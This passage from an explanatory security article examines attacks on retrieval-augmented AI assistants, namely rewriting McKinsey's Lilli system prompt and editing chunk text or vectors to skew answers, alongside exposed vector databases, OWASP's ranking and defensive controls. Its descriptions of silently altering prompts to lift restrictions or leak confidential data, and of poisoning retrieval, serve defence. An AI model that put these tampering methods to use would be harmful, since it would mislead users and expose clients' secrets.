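The model reads the system prompt with every question, so changing it can affect every user at once. The attacker doesn't need to predict what people will ask or get a passage to rank high. CodeWall suggests that an intruder could have skewed Lilli's financial advice, removed its restrictions, or told it to put confidential information into answers that consultants might paste into documents for clients.

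Changing a chunk affects fewer questions than planting a new one, but it is harder to notice. An intruder in the database can edit the genuine chunk, so no false passage has to compete with it. If the intruder edits only the text, the vector stays the same, and so does the ranking. If someone changed 25 days of leave to 15 in the leave policy's chunk, the chunk would still score 0.96 against the employee's question in the toy index, and the assistant would still cite the personnel department's file. An employee could find the correct number by opening the file, but few people do that.

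The intruder could also change only the vector. If the canteen menu's vector became (0.8, 0.6), the menu would rank first for the question about train fares. Checking documents against an approved list when they enter the index wouldn't catch either change, because both happen afterwards. Reading passages separately and counting votes, as RobustRAG does, wouldn't help if the altered chunk was the only one with the answer.

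CodeWall says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* calls this too absolute, since a database can log changes and an operator can keep earlier versions of its prompts. Without such records, the operator can't tell when answers stopped being reliable. Wharton recommends that after any intrusion, a company ask whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether earlier answers need rechecking.

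For a firm that holds its clients' secrets, theft can still be more expensive than tampering, and restoring a backup doesn't undo it. But an intruder who can rewrite a database can usually read it too, so the operator may suffer both.

### Exposed databases and OWASP's ranking

Many vector database servers don't require authentication, so an attacker doesn't need to break in. In November 2024, the security company Trend Micro searched the internet for servers running ChromaDB and Weaviate, two vector databases. It found about 240 ChromaDB servers, of which only around 40 required authentication. It also found more than 70 Weaviate servers without authentication and just over 40 with it. Trend Micro confirmed on its own ChromaDB installation that a visitor to an open server could read the stored documents, and it warned that visitors could also change and delete them.

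These counts are now out of date. All the ChromaDB servers in the scan ran versions older than 1.0.0, so none had the 2026 login flaw, though an intruder could have got into most of them without it. Version 1.0.0 came out in March 2025, and Chroma's upgrade notes say the software has not included built-in authentication since then, so operators have to supply their own.

HiddenLayer's search is more recent, but it reports versions, not how many servers required a login. A newer scan covers LiteLLM gateways, programs that pass an application's requests on to model providers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 exposed gateways, of which 294 (9.6%) accepted an example administrator key. That rate can't be applied to vector databases, but it suggests that careless installation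 was still common in AI software in September 2026.

SQL injection flaws also keep turning up. In the same month, Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026) warned of a critical one in an add-on for the website software Drupal. The add-on put filter values into its vector-database searches without sanitizing them. Many applications use filters to keep tenants' data separate, so an injection flaw there is particularly serious.

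OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. One category, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers poisoned search results, extraction of information and poor separation between tenants. It fell from eighth place in the 2025 edition to ninth in the 2026 edition, while prompt injection stayed first.

The one-place drop in the ranking is weak evidence that these weaknesses have become rarer. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP links the new edition to the growing use of agents and RAG and to changes in attackers' techniques. The article cites no incident counts, so the ranking is better read as expert advice on priorities than as a measure of how often each failure occurs. These two cases would also be hard to classify in a database of incidents, because the ChromaDB flaw involves an untrusted external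 model, which OWASP counts under supply chain risks, and the Lilli flaw was an ordinary web vulnerability that happened to give access to chunks and prompts.

### Controls that would have stopped each attack

The table compares four common controls. Separate middle columns cover the ChromaDB flaw that needed no login and the later one that needs an account.

| Control | ChromaDB, no login | ChromaDB, with an account | Lilli |
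|---|---|---|---|
| Check the login before doing anything else | Stops it | No effect | Stops an outsider |
| Accept connections only from known computers | Stops an outsider | Stops an outsider | Stops an outsider |
| Load only models the operator has approved | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Accept only field names on a fixed list | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

Without waiting for Chroma to correct the order of the checks, an operator of ChromaDB's Python server can put a separate program in front of it to reject any request without a valid login before it reaches the faulty code. Tonglet recommends using the Rust server, or else limiting network access to trusted clients. Limiting access is seldom a burden in a RAG system, because employees' browsers contact the application and only the application needs to contact the database.

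Network limits don't stop an intruder who has already taken over the application, or a dishonest employee with an account. To guard against both, the server should load only approved models and never run code that comes with a model unless someone has reviewed it. The operator can also keep the keys to other services off the server and block its outgoing connections so that it can't download models from Hugging Face.

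Narrower database permissions would have limited the damage to Lilli, even with the injection flaw. An endpoint that saves searches only needs to add rows to one table. If its database account had allowed only that, the agent could not have used the endpoint to read chat messages or rewrite system prompts.

Prompts and chunks also need to be checked after they enter the database. The application can keep a hash of each approved prompt and chunk in a separate system and compare it with a new hash just before use. A chunk's hash has to cover its vector as well as its text, or the check would miss the change to the canteen menu's vector. The check won't stop an intruder who can also write to the system that holds the hashes. Wharton recommends keeping earlier versions too, so that a company can reverse an unauthorised change.

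An intruder who reads a prompt should gain little from it. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover hidden prompts, to keep passwords and keys out of them, and not to rely on them alone to enforce permissions.

Automated scans are a weaker safeguard. ZAP, a popular free scanner for web applications, did not find the flaw when CodeWall ran it against Lilli. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* points out that most such tools test the values in a request but not the field names. Developers therefore have to search their own code for commands built from field names.
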